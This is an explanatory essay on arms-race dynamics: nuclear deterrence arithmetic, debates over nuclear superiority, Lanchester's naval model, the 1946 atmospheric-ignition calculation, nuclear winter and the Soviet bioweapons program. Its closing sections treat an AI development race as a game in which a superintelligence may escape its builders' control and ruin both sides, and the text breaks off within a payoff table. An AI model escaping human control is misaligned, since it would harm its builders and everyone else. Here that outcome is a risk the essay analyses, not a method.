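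But buying more weapons was often poor insurance. A 1966 budget paper, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, compared the ten-year cost of two missiles per thousand pounds of payload. The silo-based Minuteman II cost $4.5 million and the submarine-based Polaris $14.2 million. Per thousand pounds of payload that would work and would survive a heavy Soviet attack, Minuteman cost $62 million and Polaris $31.8 million. Polaris's cost was the same under a light attack, because the Soviets could not aim at the submarines.

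McKinzie and colleagues redid the calculation for modern Russia. One fully loaded Trident submarine, with 192 warheads, could kill or injure about 50 million people according to a standard blast model, or 24 million if everyone were inside reinforced-concrete buildings. The United States had more than 7,000 strategic warheads at the time.

Extra weapons aimed at cities bring diminishing returns because, as Leitenberg (2026) points out in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, cities don't move and their number hardly changes. An attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons, called counterforce, has no such fixed list of targets. McKinzie and colleagues simulated an attack on Russia's nuclear forces that needed 1,289 warheads, 720 of them for missile silos. If Russia had built more silos, the attack would have needed more warheads.

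### More weapons on both sides

Extra warheads might still make war less likely if both sides have them. *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (Intriligator and Brito, 1984) models a missile war between two nuclear states and finds that an arms race can lead to peace and a disarming race can lead to war, depending on the size of the two arsenals at the start and end of the race.

*The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* explains the model's two thresholds for expected retaliation. A state won't start a war if it expects retaliation above the higher threshold. Below the lower one, it will still consider war as a way to settle a dispute. Between the two, it is not inclined to attack, but nothing reliably deters it.

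Suppose, as a simplification, that each missile fired in a surprise attack destroys half an enemy missile on average, that 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, and that fewer than 20 are too few to matter. If each side has 30 missiles and one fires them all, the other has 15 left, so both have reason to consider attacking first. If each has 100, the victim has 50 left, and deterrence is shaky. If each has 200, the victim has 100 left, so neither side attacks. In this example, two states that each cut their arsenals from 200 missiles to 30 would make an attack more likely.

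If each attacking missile destroys an average of *k* enemy missiles and each side has *M* missiles, the victim keeps *M*(1 − *k*). For 100 to survive, each side needs at least 100/(1 − *k*) missiles. That is 200 if *k* is 0.5, 500 if *k* is 0.8, and 2,000 if *k* is 0.95. If *k* is 1 or more, no number is enough.

The argument fails if missiles become good enough at destroying other missiles. A missile that carries several accurate warheads may destroy several silos, which would raise *k* above 1. Intriligator and Brito themselves found that a race to build better weapons can make crises less stable.

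It also fails if only one side builds. Suppose A goes from 200 missiles to 400 while B stays at 200. A can now destroy B's whole force, and B needs 100 more missiles to be safe again. When *k* is below 1, B needs less than one new missile for each one A adds, so two states that want only security will eventually stop. When *k* is above 1, each reply has to be larger than the move that provoked it, and even two such states have no natural stopping point.

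The sociologist Thomas Mayer varied the conditions for deterrence and attack in Intriligator and Brito's model and in some cases reached different conclusions. They answered in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* (1986) that a theoretical model's results depend entirely on its assumptions. That is a fair defense, but it means the model can't by itself establish that the Cold War build-up kept the peace. The model also assumes that each side knows how much destruction would deter the other, but McNamara admitted he was guessing at the amount.

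### Does superiority win crises?

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that a larger arsenal helps a state in a crisis even when both sides can retaliate. He starts from Schelling's idea that a nuclear crisis is a contest in running risks. The earlier threshold of 1/(1 + *X*) also gives the largest risk of war worth running, if *X* is the loss from a nuclear war divided by the gain from getting one's way. When *X* is 99, that risk is 1 percent. If superior forces could halve the damage a state would suffer, *X* falls to 49.5 and the state can run a risk of about 2 percent, so a rival that still faces the full loss should give way first.

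Kroenig tested the argument on 52 "crisis dyads", or pairs of nuclear states in a crisis. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of a later book, he reports that the superior state was over ten times more likely than the inferior one to achieve its basic goals.

The 52 dyads come from only 20 crises. A crisis that involves several countries produces several dyads, which are not independent evidence. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, that the superior and inferior sides prevailed at similar rates in those 20 crises.

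Sechser and Fuhrmann's own study, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), covered more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to change course. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. This is a broader test than Kroenig's, but it addresses a different question, because nuclear weapons could be useless for coercing a country that has none and still matter in a standoff between two nuclear states.

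Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalyzed Kroenig's data and found that his result disappeared under reasonable changes to the coding and the statistical model. The evidence pointed instead to an advantage from having an assured second strike. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that such studies disagree because different crises work in different ways, so the results depend heavily on which crises a researcher includes and how.

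There is also a selection problem. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* notes that governments can see the balance of forces before they enter a crisis. If weaker states stay out of crises they expect to lose, counting who won the crises that did happen will miss much of the effect of superiority. With only 20 crises, no statistical method is likely to settle the question.

Jervis argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) that a lead in warheads means little if the other side can still destroy you. In the formula, extra weapons help in a crisis only if they reduce *X*. McNamara's 1966 memorandum contains estimates of how much they might. Between 30 and 45 percent of Americans would die if the Soviets attacked American forces and cities in 1971, compared with 28 percent if the United States struck first. Measured against the worst case, striking first would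 cut the loss by a little over a third, which raises the tolerable risk from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. A government that cared somewhat more about the issue at stake could easily make up for that advantage.

The most important case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States had many times more strategic warheads than the Soviet Union and Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Kroenig's side can cite this outcome as support. But the United States also had overwhelming conventional forces in the Caribbean, and it made concessions, promising not to invade Cuba and privately agreeing to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Six of Kennedy's senior advisers, including McNamara, wrote in 1982 that the crisis had shown how little nuclear superiority mattered. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) likewise concludes that leaders in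 nuclear crises found superiority irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst.

### Can a first strike work again?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press accept that superiority matters only if it limits damage, but argue that it increasingly can. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they modeled an American surprise attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces and found a good chance of destroying all of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they attributed the change to better accuracy and sensors. By their estimate, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance three decades later. Satellites, drones and fast data processing also make it easier to find mobile missiles, which rely on hiding for protection.

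If this is right, both the state that improves its weapons and the state that responds stand to gain. Lieber and Press add that governments have never behaved as if a secure second strike were enough. During the Cold War, the United States spent heavily on tracking Soviet submarines and on missiles accurate enough to hit silos. This is some evidence that officials valued counterforce, though the missile gap showed that the armed services can want new weapons for their own reasons.

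A first strike has to be nearly perfect before it is much use to a president. The attack that McKinzie and colleagues simulated severely damaged more than 90 percent of Russia's silos and sank every submarine in port, but it could not hit submarines at sea. If one American submarine can cause 50 million casualties, missing one Russian submarine could be a catastrophe. Counterforce weapons are therefore more likely to make a rival nervous than to make their owner safe, and a nervous rival usually responds by building more weapons or giving orders to fire them sooner.

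### Defenses that look like threats

Even defending cities against missiles can threaten a rival's ability to retaliate after an attack (its second strike). Suppose the rival has 1,000 missiles and the defense can intercept 80. The defense barely matters if the rival fires first, but it can stop most of the 100 missiles left after a surprise attack destroys 900.

McNamara used this reasoning against NIKE-X, a proposed American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy. In the 1966 budget memorandum, he compared the costs of two versions of a defensive program with what the Soviets would have to spend to restore their ability to retaliate.

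| American defense | Cost to develop and build | Soviet reply | Ten-year cost of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, with local defense of 25 cities | $10.3 billion | 200 mobile missiles | about $10 billion |
| Heavy, with local defense of 52 cities | $19.8 billion | 650 mobile missiles | about $20 billion |

The Soviets could cancel each defense for about what the Americans had spent on it. *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X*, a U.S. Department of Defense draft memorandum to President Johnson from December 1966, predicted that the Soviets would have to do so, which would leave the United States "no better off than we were before".

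In the game, each side chooses whether to build without seeing the other's choice. But a national missile defense takes years to build in full view, so the other side can respond before it is finished. If the response is certain and costs no more than the defense, a state has no reason to start building, even if it would like to be the only one with a defense.

American officials did not follow this reasoning consistently. They were already adding multiple warheads to their missiles as a hedge against Soviet defenses that might never appear. In the 1967 speech where he explained assured destruction, McNamara also announced a light ABM system against China, although the December draft had said the Chinese threat did not yet require one. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty that limited each to two ABM sites, and in 1974 they cut that to one. The United States withdrew from the treaty in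 2002.

### Battleships

Each extra warhead aimed at cities adds less value than the one before. Battleships, however, fought other battleships, so the value of an extra one depended on how many the enemy had.

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of such a fight. Two fleets of identical ships, with sizes *A* and *B*, fire at each other, and each shrinks at a rate proportional to the size of the other. The difference *A*² − *B*² stays the same throughout the battle, so if *A* is the larger fleet's starting size and *B* the smaller's, the larger fleet has √(*A*² − *B*²) ships left when the smaller is destroyed.

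When war broke out that August, Britain had about 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers and Germany had about 17. In Lanchester's model, Britain would have sunk the whole German fleet and had 23 ships left. If Germany had built 8 more, Britain would have had only about 15 left. But if Britain had also built 8 more, it would have had 27 left, and Germany would have paid for 8 ships only to end up slightly worse off than if neither country had built more.

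The race had intensified after Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. The ship was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that they lost much of their value, including Britain's own large fleet of them. This narrowed Britain's lead over Germany, which in 1908 raised its building rate to four large ships a year. Early in 1909 British ministers came to believe, mistakenly, that Germany was secretly building even faster. The Admiralty asked for six new ships, ministers who wanted to limit spending offered four, and after a public outcry Britain built eight.

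Britain depended on its shipping lanes, so it had good reason to match every German ship. Germany's case for racing was much weaker. Britain had more shipyards, needed its navy more, and made clear it would keep its lead. The German fleet also helped push Britain toward France and Russia. Two rivals in the same race can thus have quite different payoffs. Racing was Britain's best reply to a German build-up, but Germany would probably have done better not to start one.

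### Do arms races lead to war?

Sophia Arlt notes that people often cite the Anglo-German arms race as evidence that arms races cause wars, and the Cold War as evidence that they prevent them. Political scientists have tried to improve on these single examples by counting many cases.

Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) was the first influential count of how often disputes with and without arms races ended in war. For 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965, he checked whether the two countries had been rapidly arming against each other. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race, compared with 3 of the 71 without one.

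Many of the 23 wars were parts of the two world wars, because Wallace had counted each pair of countries separately. Paul Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) merged disputes that belonged together and used a simpler measure of arming, and most of Wallace's effect disappeared. A quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars in the sample had no mutual build-up before them.

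In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample re-examined the disagreement and found that mutual build-ups made a dispute between major powers more likely to end in war, but nuclear weapons made it less likely. The evidence linking build-ups to war comes mostly from the age of battleships, so it may have little bearing on states that can destroy each other.

All of these studies began with disputes, so they could not count arms races that prevented disputes. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tried to fix this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by identifying conventional arms races among long-standing rivals, whether or not the rivals had a dispute. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to get into disputes and to go to war, which is evidence against the idea that conventional build-ups usually deter.

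It is still hard to tell whether the arms caused the wars. Countries arm when they expect to fight, and the hostility that leads to an arms race can lead to war even without the race. Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes part of this problem, but relations between two rivals change over time, and the rivals are likely to arm most when relations are worst.

Charles Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) that a build-up should be judged against the other policies the state could have chosen in the same situation, not by the correlation between arms races and war. If a rival is bent on expansion, or if attacking is easier than defending, arming may be the safest option, even if war follows. In that case the situation caused both the arms race and the war, and restraint might have brought the war sooner or led to defeat. A build-up is itself dangerous when bad analysis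 or domestic politics leads a state to arm despite having a better option, such as building a force that can defend without threatening others or offering mutual limits.

Glaser's test requires judging each rival's aims, and the rivals themselves are unsure of each other's aims. But it does explain how the same act can be sensible in one race and foolish in another. Building the first submarines that could survive an attack made the United States safer without making anyone else much less secure, but adding a missile defense that the Soviets could cheaply overwhelm would not have made it safer.

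### The build-up in 2026

The world's nuclear arsenals are growing again. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

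New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, held each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026 without a successor. The United States could now add warheads fairly quickly by putting more of them on existing missiles and reactivating empty launchers, according to SIPRI's analysis in Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. Americans who favor this point to China, which has about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and has loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields.

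By McNamara's standard, an American lead of several thousand warheads over China should matter very little, and so should China's next few hundred, as long as enough of China's existing force could survive an attack. But China's leaders may doubt that enough would survive, because American missiles can now destroy silos and American defenses might intercept the few missiles left. New silos help with that problem even if some are empty, because attacking them uses up American warheads. At two warheads per silo, an attack on 300 silos would take 600 warheads, more than a third of what New START allowed the United States to deploy.

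An American planner who wants to be able to destroy China's silos needs hundreds of additional warheads, while one who wants only to retaliate needs none. Russia, which also has to worry about surviving an attack, would see the additional warheads but could not tell that they were meant for China.

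## What happens when a weapon endangers its owner?

An extra missile endangers its owner mostly through a rival's response, but some weapons could ruin their owner even if no rival did anything. Hopes that the fear of losing control will slow down AI developers rest on the assumption that nobody would knowingly build such a weapon. In the game of building, harm to the builder turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but the prospect of harm deters a real builder only if the builder believes in it and expects it to outweigh the gain. Governments have faced such dangers with atomic bombs and germ weapons.

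### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to discuss how to build a bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was interested in using the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei, which would release far more energy. He asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion set off others, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer was worried enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

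Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, did a quick calculation and found the idea incredibly unlikely. In a 1991 interview, Bethe called it "absolute nonsense" and said that Teller had soon agreed. The science writer John Horgan reprints the interview in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023).

In August 1946, a year after the bombs fell on Japan, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a fuller calculation in the Los Alamos report LA-602. They compared how fast very hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. At such temperatures, electrons radiate as they swerve past nuclei, and most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Where the physics was uncertain, they chose the assumption that made the estimated danger greater. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse every time they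 collided hard enough.

Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and the fire could sustain itself if this ratio fell below 1. It shrank as the air got hotter, reaching a low of about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. That margin is thin, but no bomb could have started the reaction. It would have had to heat a ball of air 57 meters in radius to that temperature, and the first atomic bomb released roughly a hundred million times too little energy. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes another reason for confidence from the report, that electrons in a larger fireball would lose even more energy to light. The three physicists still recommended more work because the argument was complex and no experiment had tested it.

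Compton gave a more alarming account in a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that he had let the project continue because the calculated chance of catastrophe was slightly below a certain limit. Inside Science gives the limit as three in a million, while Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth as large. When a physicist revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Bethe later said that Compton had never seen the calculations.

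Bethe's version is more believable, partly because a calculation like the one in LA-602 doesn't produce a probability. It shows that the fire goes out if the physics is right. Any remaining risk was the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, which they had no way to calculate.

If Compton did apply a limit of three in a million, it was less cautious than it sounds. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so that chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths. More people than that were dying in the war every day, so someone who counted only the living, and not the people who would never be born, could have thought the risk worth taking to end the war sooner.

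Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton therefore considered igniting the atmosphere worse than losing the war, and would presumably have stopped if he had thought the danger was large. But stopping would not have removed the danger, because a German test would have ignited the same air, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). If the Americans had found that the danger was real, they would have had a good reason to tell the Germans.

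Ord doubts that the physicists checked well enough. Secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing their work, and they were judging the safety of a weapon they wanted their country to have. He also cites the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, which Los Alamos expected to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much because a form of lithium the designers had treated as inert also reacted.

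Castle Bravo shows that these laboratories could get an important calculation badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence about ignition. Castle Bravo's designers needed an accurate number, while LA-602 only had to show that losses exceeded gains, and it used assumptions that made ignition look more likely. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan includes, Teller had another group redo the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and it reached essentially the same conclusion. Ord's complaint about who did the checking still stands, because a mistake would have killed people in every country, and a handful of scientists in one of them decided that the risk was negligible.

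The Germans had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be controlled with certainty, and getting no final answer. Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. But Speer says his reports to Hitler on his talks with the physicists confirmed Hitler's view that the project offered little, so the danger was at most an extra reason to neglect it.

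### Starving the attacker

Using nuclear weapons could cause a nuclear winter. Bombs dropped on cities start widespread fires, and if those fires merge into a firestorm, the rising air can carry soot into the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere is above the weather, so soot there can stay for years. Sunlight heats the black particles, which lifts them higher, and winds spread them around the world. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so temperatures and rainfall drop and crops fail. The soot also damages the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates the additional skin cancer deaths this would cause in the United States, China and Russia, the three countries with the most warheads.

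The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped introduce the theory of nuclear winter in the early 1980s, saw that even if the United States destroyed the Soviet Union and suffered little retaliation, smoke from the burning Soviet cities could threaten American survival. Robock and Toon (2012) argue in *Self-assured destruction* that this remains true of today's much smaller arsenals.

The earlier formula for the value of an attack was (1 − *r*) − *rX*, where *r* is the chance of retaliation and *X* is the harm it would do, measured against a gain of 1. If soot from the attack also does the attacker harm *S*, the value becomes (1 − *r*) − *rX* − *S*. When *S* is greater than 1, attacking is a loss even if *r* is zero, so an attacker with a perfect first strike, which MAD would not deter, would still have a reason to hold back.

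The argument is weaker once a war has started. Suppose that in the game of use, soot from the first attack costs each side a further 10, and soot from a second attack adds only 0.5 because the sky is already dark. If B strikes, A loses 15 by holding back and 14.5 by striking, so A should still strike. But if A is unsure whether B will attack, holding back is now better as long as A puts the chance below 96 percent, up from two thirds without the soot. If the second attack added 2 instead of 0.5, A would do better to hold back even after being attacked, and the game would become harmony. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the damage levels off. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by Congress, says the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough.

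The most widely cited estimates of the famine come from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*. They modeled six wars that would put 5 million to 150 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere, and concluded that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. According to Rutgers University's *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*, global calorie production would fall 7 percent after the smallest of these wars and about 90 percent after the largest. Crops would suffer most in the middle and high latitudes, where the United States and Russia are.

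PreventionWeb describes a separate Penn State model in which corn production falls by 7 percent after the smallest war and 80 percent after the largest. The two models give fairly similar results for how a given amount of soot would affect farming. But both take the amount of soot as an input, and scientists disagree most about that amount.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires and predicted less soot and milder effects. The review *Extinction of the human species* contrasts this result with Xia's. The National Academies did no modeling of their own and did not choose between the two results. They found that some of the largest uncertainties are how much there is to burn in a modern city, whether rubble burns well, and how high the smoke would rise. They also noted that some earlier studies had assumed countries would use all their warheads, when about half is more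 likely. Surviving countries could prevent much of the famine if they kept trading and quickly changed what they grew.

Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. The laboratories stand to lose if a first strike comes to look suicidal, and some of the university scientists want to abolish nuclear weapons. These motives are a reason to check both sides' assumptions, but they aren't evidence of how well a city burns. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

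Like the risk of retaliation, the risk of a nuclear winter can deter a government that isn't sure it would happen. Robock and Toon calculate that 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, with about 0.03 percent of the explosive power of the world's arsenals, could cut farm output in parts of the United States and China by about 20 percent for four years. But the danger has done little to stop governments from owning nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia each still have thousands of warheads, most of them far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

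The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. In *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) attribute part of this decline to the theory of nuclear winter. The theory may have contributed, since the total peaked only a few years after Sagan and his colleagues published it. But the Cold War was ending at the same time, which is probably enough to explain most of the decline, and countries are now adding warheads again. Robock and colleagues acknowledge that every nuclear-armed state still bases its doctrine on being ready to use its nuclear weapons.

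A government can take nuclear winter seriously and still have reasons to want nuclear weapons. A warhead in a silo produces no soot, so a state that expects never to fire it can benefit from whatever deterrence it provides. Military planners may also believe they could limit the damage by aiming at missile fields instead of cities.

### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

Biological weapons spread disease, and the disease can spread back to whoever released it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war but not their possession, and many countries that joined reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The United States started a biological weapons program during the Second World War. By the late 1960s it had stockpiled several agents, including anthrax, and trials over the Pacific had suggested that a single aircraft could infect people across more than a thousand square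 kilometers.

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit itself to defensive research. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. From the speech alone, this looks like a clear case of a government rejecting a weapon because it was too dangerous to own.

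The United States gave up germ weapons mainly because they were of little use. They took days to work, and their effects depended on the weather. The United States could also answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, as Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire. Giving up germ weapons let the country appear restrained while sacrificing little military power, at a time when the war in Vietnam was drawing criticism. The danger to the United States from its own weapons was real but mattered less. Most of the American agents, including anthrax, don't spread easily from person to person, so an attack with them was unlikely to start an epidemic that would reach the United States.

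Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, gave another reason. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that only a few countries could afford them, which suited the United States. Germ weapons might be cheap, and by perfecting them the United States was endangering itself, because it was showing poorer countries how to threaten American cities.

Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to agree. In terms of the four games, the United States acted as if it were in a harmony game. It kept its nuclear weapons, which it considered useful, though they were even more dangerous to the world.

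### The Soviet program

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it provided for no inspections and created no organization to check compliance. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted these gaps partly because they had already given up the weapons and didn't think a cheater would gain much.

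The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its program. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Their work included plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person. In 1971, a smallpox outbreak had killed three people in the Soviet city of Aralsk, and a former senior Soviet health official later said a weapons test had caused it. Doctors contained the outbreak by vaccinating tens of thousands of people. Soviet planners apparently thought vaccines, quarantine and distance from the target would keep the danger manageable.

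Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had hidden their program better. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding the Soviets false reports of secret work. Soviet scientists also had a professional reason to support the Soviet program, which brought money and prestige to molecular biology, a field in which the country had fallen behind.

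If Alibek is right, the Soviets were in a failed stag hunt, and inspections proving that the Americans had stopped might have persuaded them to stop too. But the Soviets may have wanted the weapons even more if the United States had none, as a state in a prisoner's dilemma would. In that case, only the threat of being caught and punished could have stopped them. Because the treaty provided for no inspections, they would have continued their weapons program in either case.

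The program's deadliest known accident happened on April 2, 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people now called Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. Alibek heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional Communist Party chief at the time, admitted that the military was responsible.

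Meselson and colleagues investigated in Sverdlovsk and published their findings in *Science* in 1994. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, directly downwind of the plant, and animals had died as far as 50 kilometers away along the same line. The team identified at least 66 deaths, but the total may have been higher because the KGB had confiscated hospital records. The plant had probably released less than a gram of spores.

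A weapon can endanger its owner's citizens without endangering the officials who order it. After the accident, the Soviet government moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, a remote town in Kazakhstan, where Alibek's team developed a more potent version. The people who died were mostly workers and local residents, while the people who made the decisions lived in Moscow and could blame the deaths on contaminated meat.

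### What three cases can support

In all three cases, fear of the weapon did more to discourage using it than building it. Neither superpower attacked the other with nuclear or biological weapons, although both had built large stocks. But the threat of nuclear retaliation may explain most of that restraint. Japan faced no such threat in China, where it spread plague and cholera during the Second World War and reportedly made thousands of its own soldiers ill in a 1942 campaign.

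The evidence about building is somewhat better, because the builders had different reasons for going ahead. The Los Alamos physicists concluded that the danger did not exist. Nuclear planners thought they could control the danger by not firing their weapons, and Soviet officials treated the deaths at Sverdlovsk as acceptable. The only government that gave up a weapon had the least use for it.

Projects abandoned early as too dangerous may have left few records, so well-known cases probably make builders look more reckless than they are. In 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard described a cobalt bomb whose fallout could in principle kill everyone on earth. No country is known to have built one. But such a bomb would also have been nearly useless in war, so we can't tell whether the danger or the lack of benefit discouraged governments.

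None of these builders believed that building or testing the weapon carried a substantial chance of destroying them. Igniting the atmosphere would have destroyed them, but the physicists had ruled that out before the first test. The cases therefore provide little evidence of what people would do if they thought the chance was one in ten but expected enormous gains if they survived.

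## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

### A weapon that spares its user

In 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued that the nuclear arms race is a poor guide to how people will treat dangerous AI. A nuclear weapon harms the enemy and leaves its user intact unless the enemy retaliates. An AI system that escapes control threatens everyone, including the people who built it. Shah made the point in an interview with Asya Bergal and other researchers at AI Impacts. In an online discussion afterward, he proposed three conditions for a standoff like MAD:

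1. Two or more actors compete with each other.
2. If only one of them deploys a certain technology, it destroys the other and leaves the user as it was.
3. If both deploy the technology, it destroys both.

The second condition fails for AI accidents, because an uncontrolled system would ruin both sides even if only one of them had built it.

One reader objected that mutually assured destruction (MAD) also involves shared destruction. On this view, an AI company has the same kind of reason to avoid releasing a superintelligence that would kill its own staff as the United States has to avoid attacking Russia. If governments were willing to run terrible risks with nuclear weapons, people might run similar risks with AI.

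Shah replied that the second condition explains why anyone races. If AI were useless and only endangered the world, neither side would want to deploy it, as in MAD, but neither would bother to build it either. The first country to get nuclear weapons could use them safely, so countries had a reason to hurry. Shah suggested that expecting an AI race because there was a nuclear one is like expecting rain today because it rained yesterday, when yesterday was cloudy and today is sunny.

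The two eventually agreed that the first nuclear race is little or no evidence that a similar AI race will happen, but that if one did, the dangers of mutually assured destruction might return. The reader pointed out that this makes preventing a race more valuable.

Shah's argument is right about AI that nobody can control. But developers hope to control what they build, and a controlled superintelligence might be the kind of weapon his second condition describes. A builder therefore faces a gamble between a prize and a disaster. Shah's conditions don't settle whether the gamble is worth taking, which depends on the odds and the stakes. Shah told Bergal that AI had about a 90 percent chance of being safe without extra effort from people like him. He was talking only about AI systems whose goals bring them into conflict with humans, and he later said that on another day he might have answered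 80 or 95 percent.

### Horses inside the same walls

Grace's essay comparing AI developers to chess champions at a checkers tournament takes its title from another analogy, in which several cities each try to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one. Each horse might contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing other cities drag in horses gives a city little reason to want the biggest one in its own town square. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) had already made the point without the analogy, arguing that one side can win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead, but that the AI itself may win an AI race.

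Some readers thought the Trojan horse image was misleading because soldiers hidden in a rival city's horse would sack only that city, while a superintelligence that escaped from a rival would destroy you too. One reader suggested changing the image so that the competitors all live in the same city and drag their horses into different districts.

This correction changes what a cautious city should do. In Grace's version, a city that leaves its horse outside is safe whatever the others do, but if the cities share walls, it is safe only if all the others leave theirs outside too. If a neighbor has already brought one in, a city that refuses to do the same faces the same danger with no chance of the treasure. Another reader concluded that a competitor's only rational strategies are to race as hard as possible or to stop the whole game. These are the two stable outcomes of a stag hunt.

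### The chance of disaster that changes the game

The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* models this gamble as a game in which two rivals each choose to build a superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one builds, it loses control of the system with probability *q*, and both sides get −*D*. Otherwise, the builder gets *W* and its rival gets −*W*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first system permanently determines the outcome, whether or not its builder controls it.

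One side's average payoffs are then:

- Build alone: (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*
- Both pause: 0
- Both build: −*qD*, because the even chances of *W* and −*W* cancel out
- Pause alone: −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*

If its rival pauses, a side can build alone or pause too. Building is better when (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*. Rearranging gives a threshold for *q*, which the post calls *q\**:

*q\** = *W*/(*W* + *D*)

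The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold, where the best response to a rival's pause is to build, and a stag hunt above it, where the best response is to pause too.

Suppose *W* is 10 and *D* is 90, so losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is then 10/100, or 10 percent.

| One side's payoff | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
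| Build alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Pause alone | −14 | −26 |
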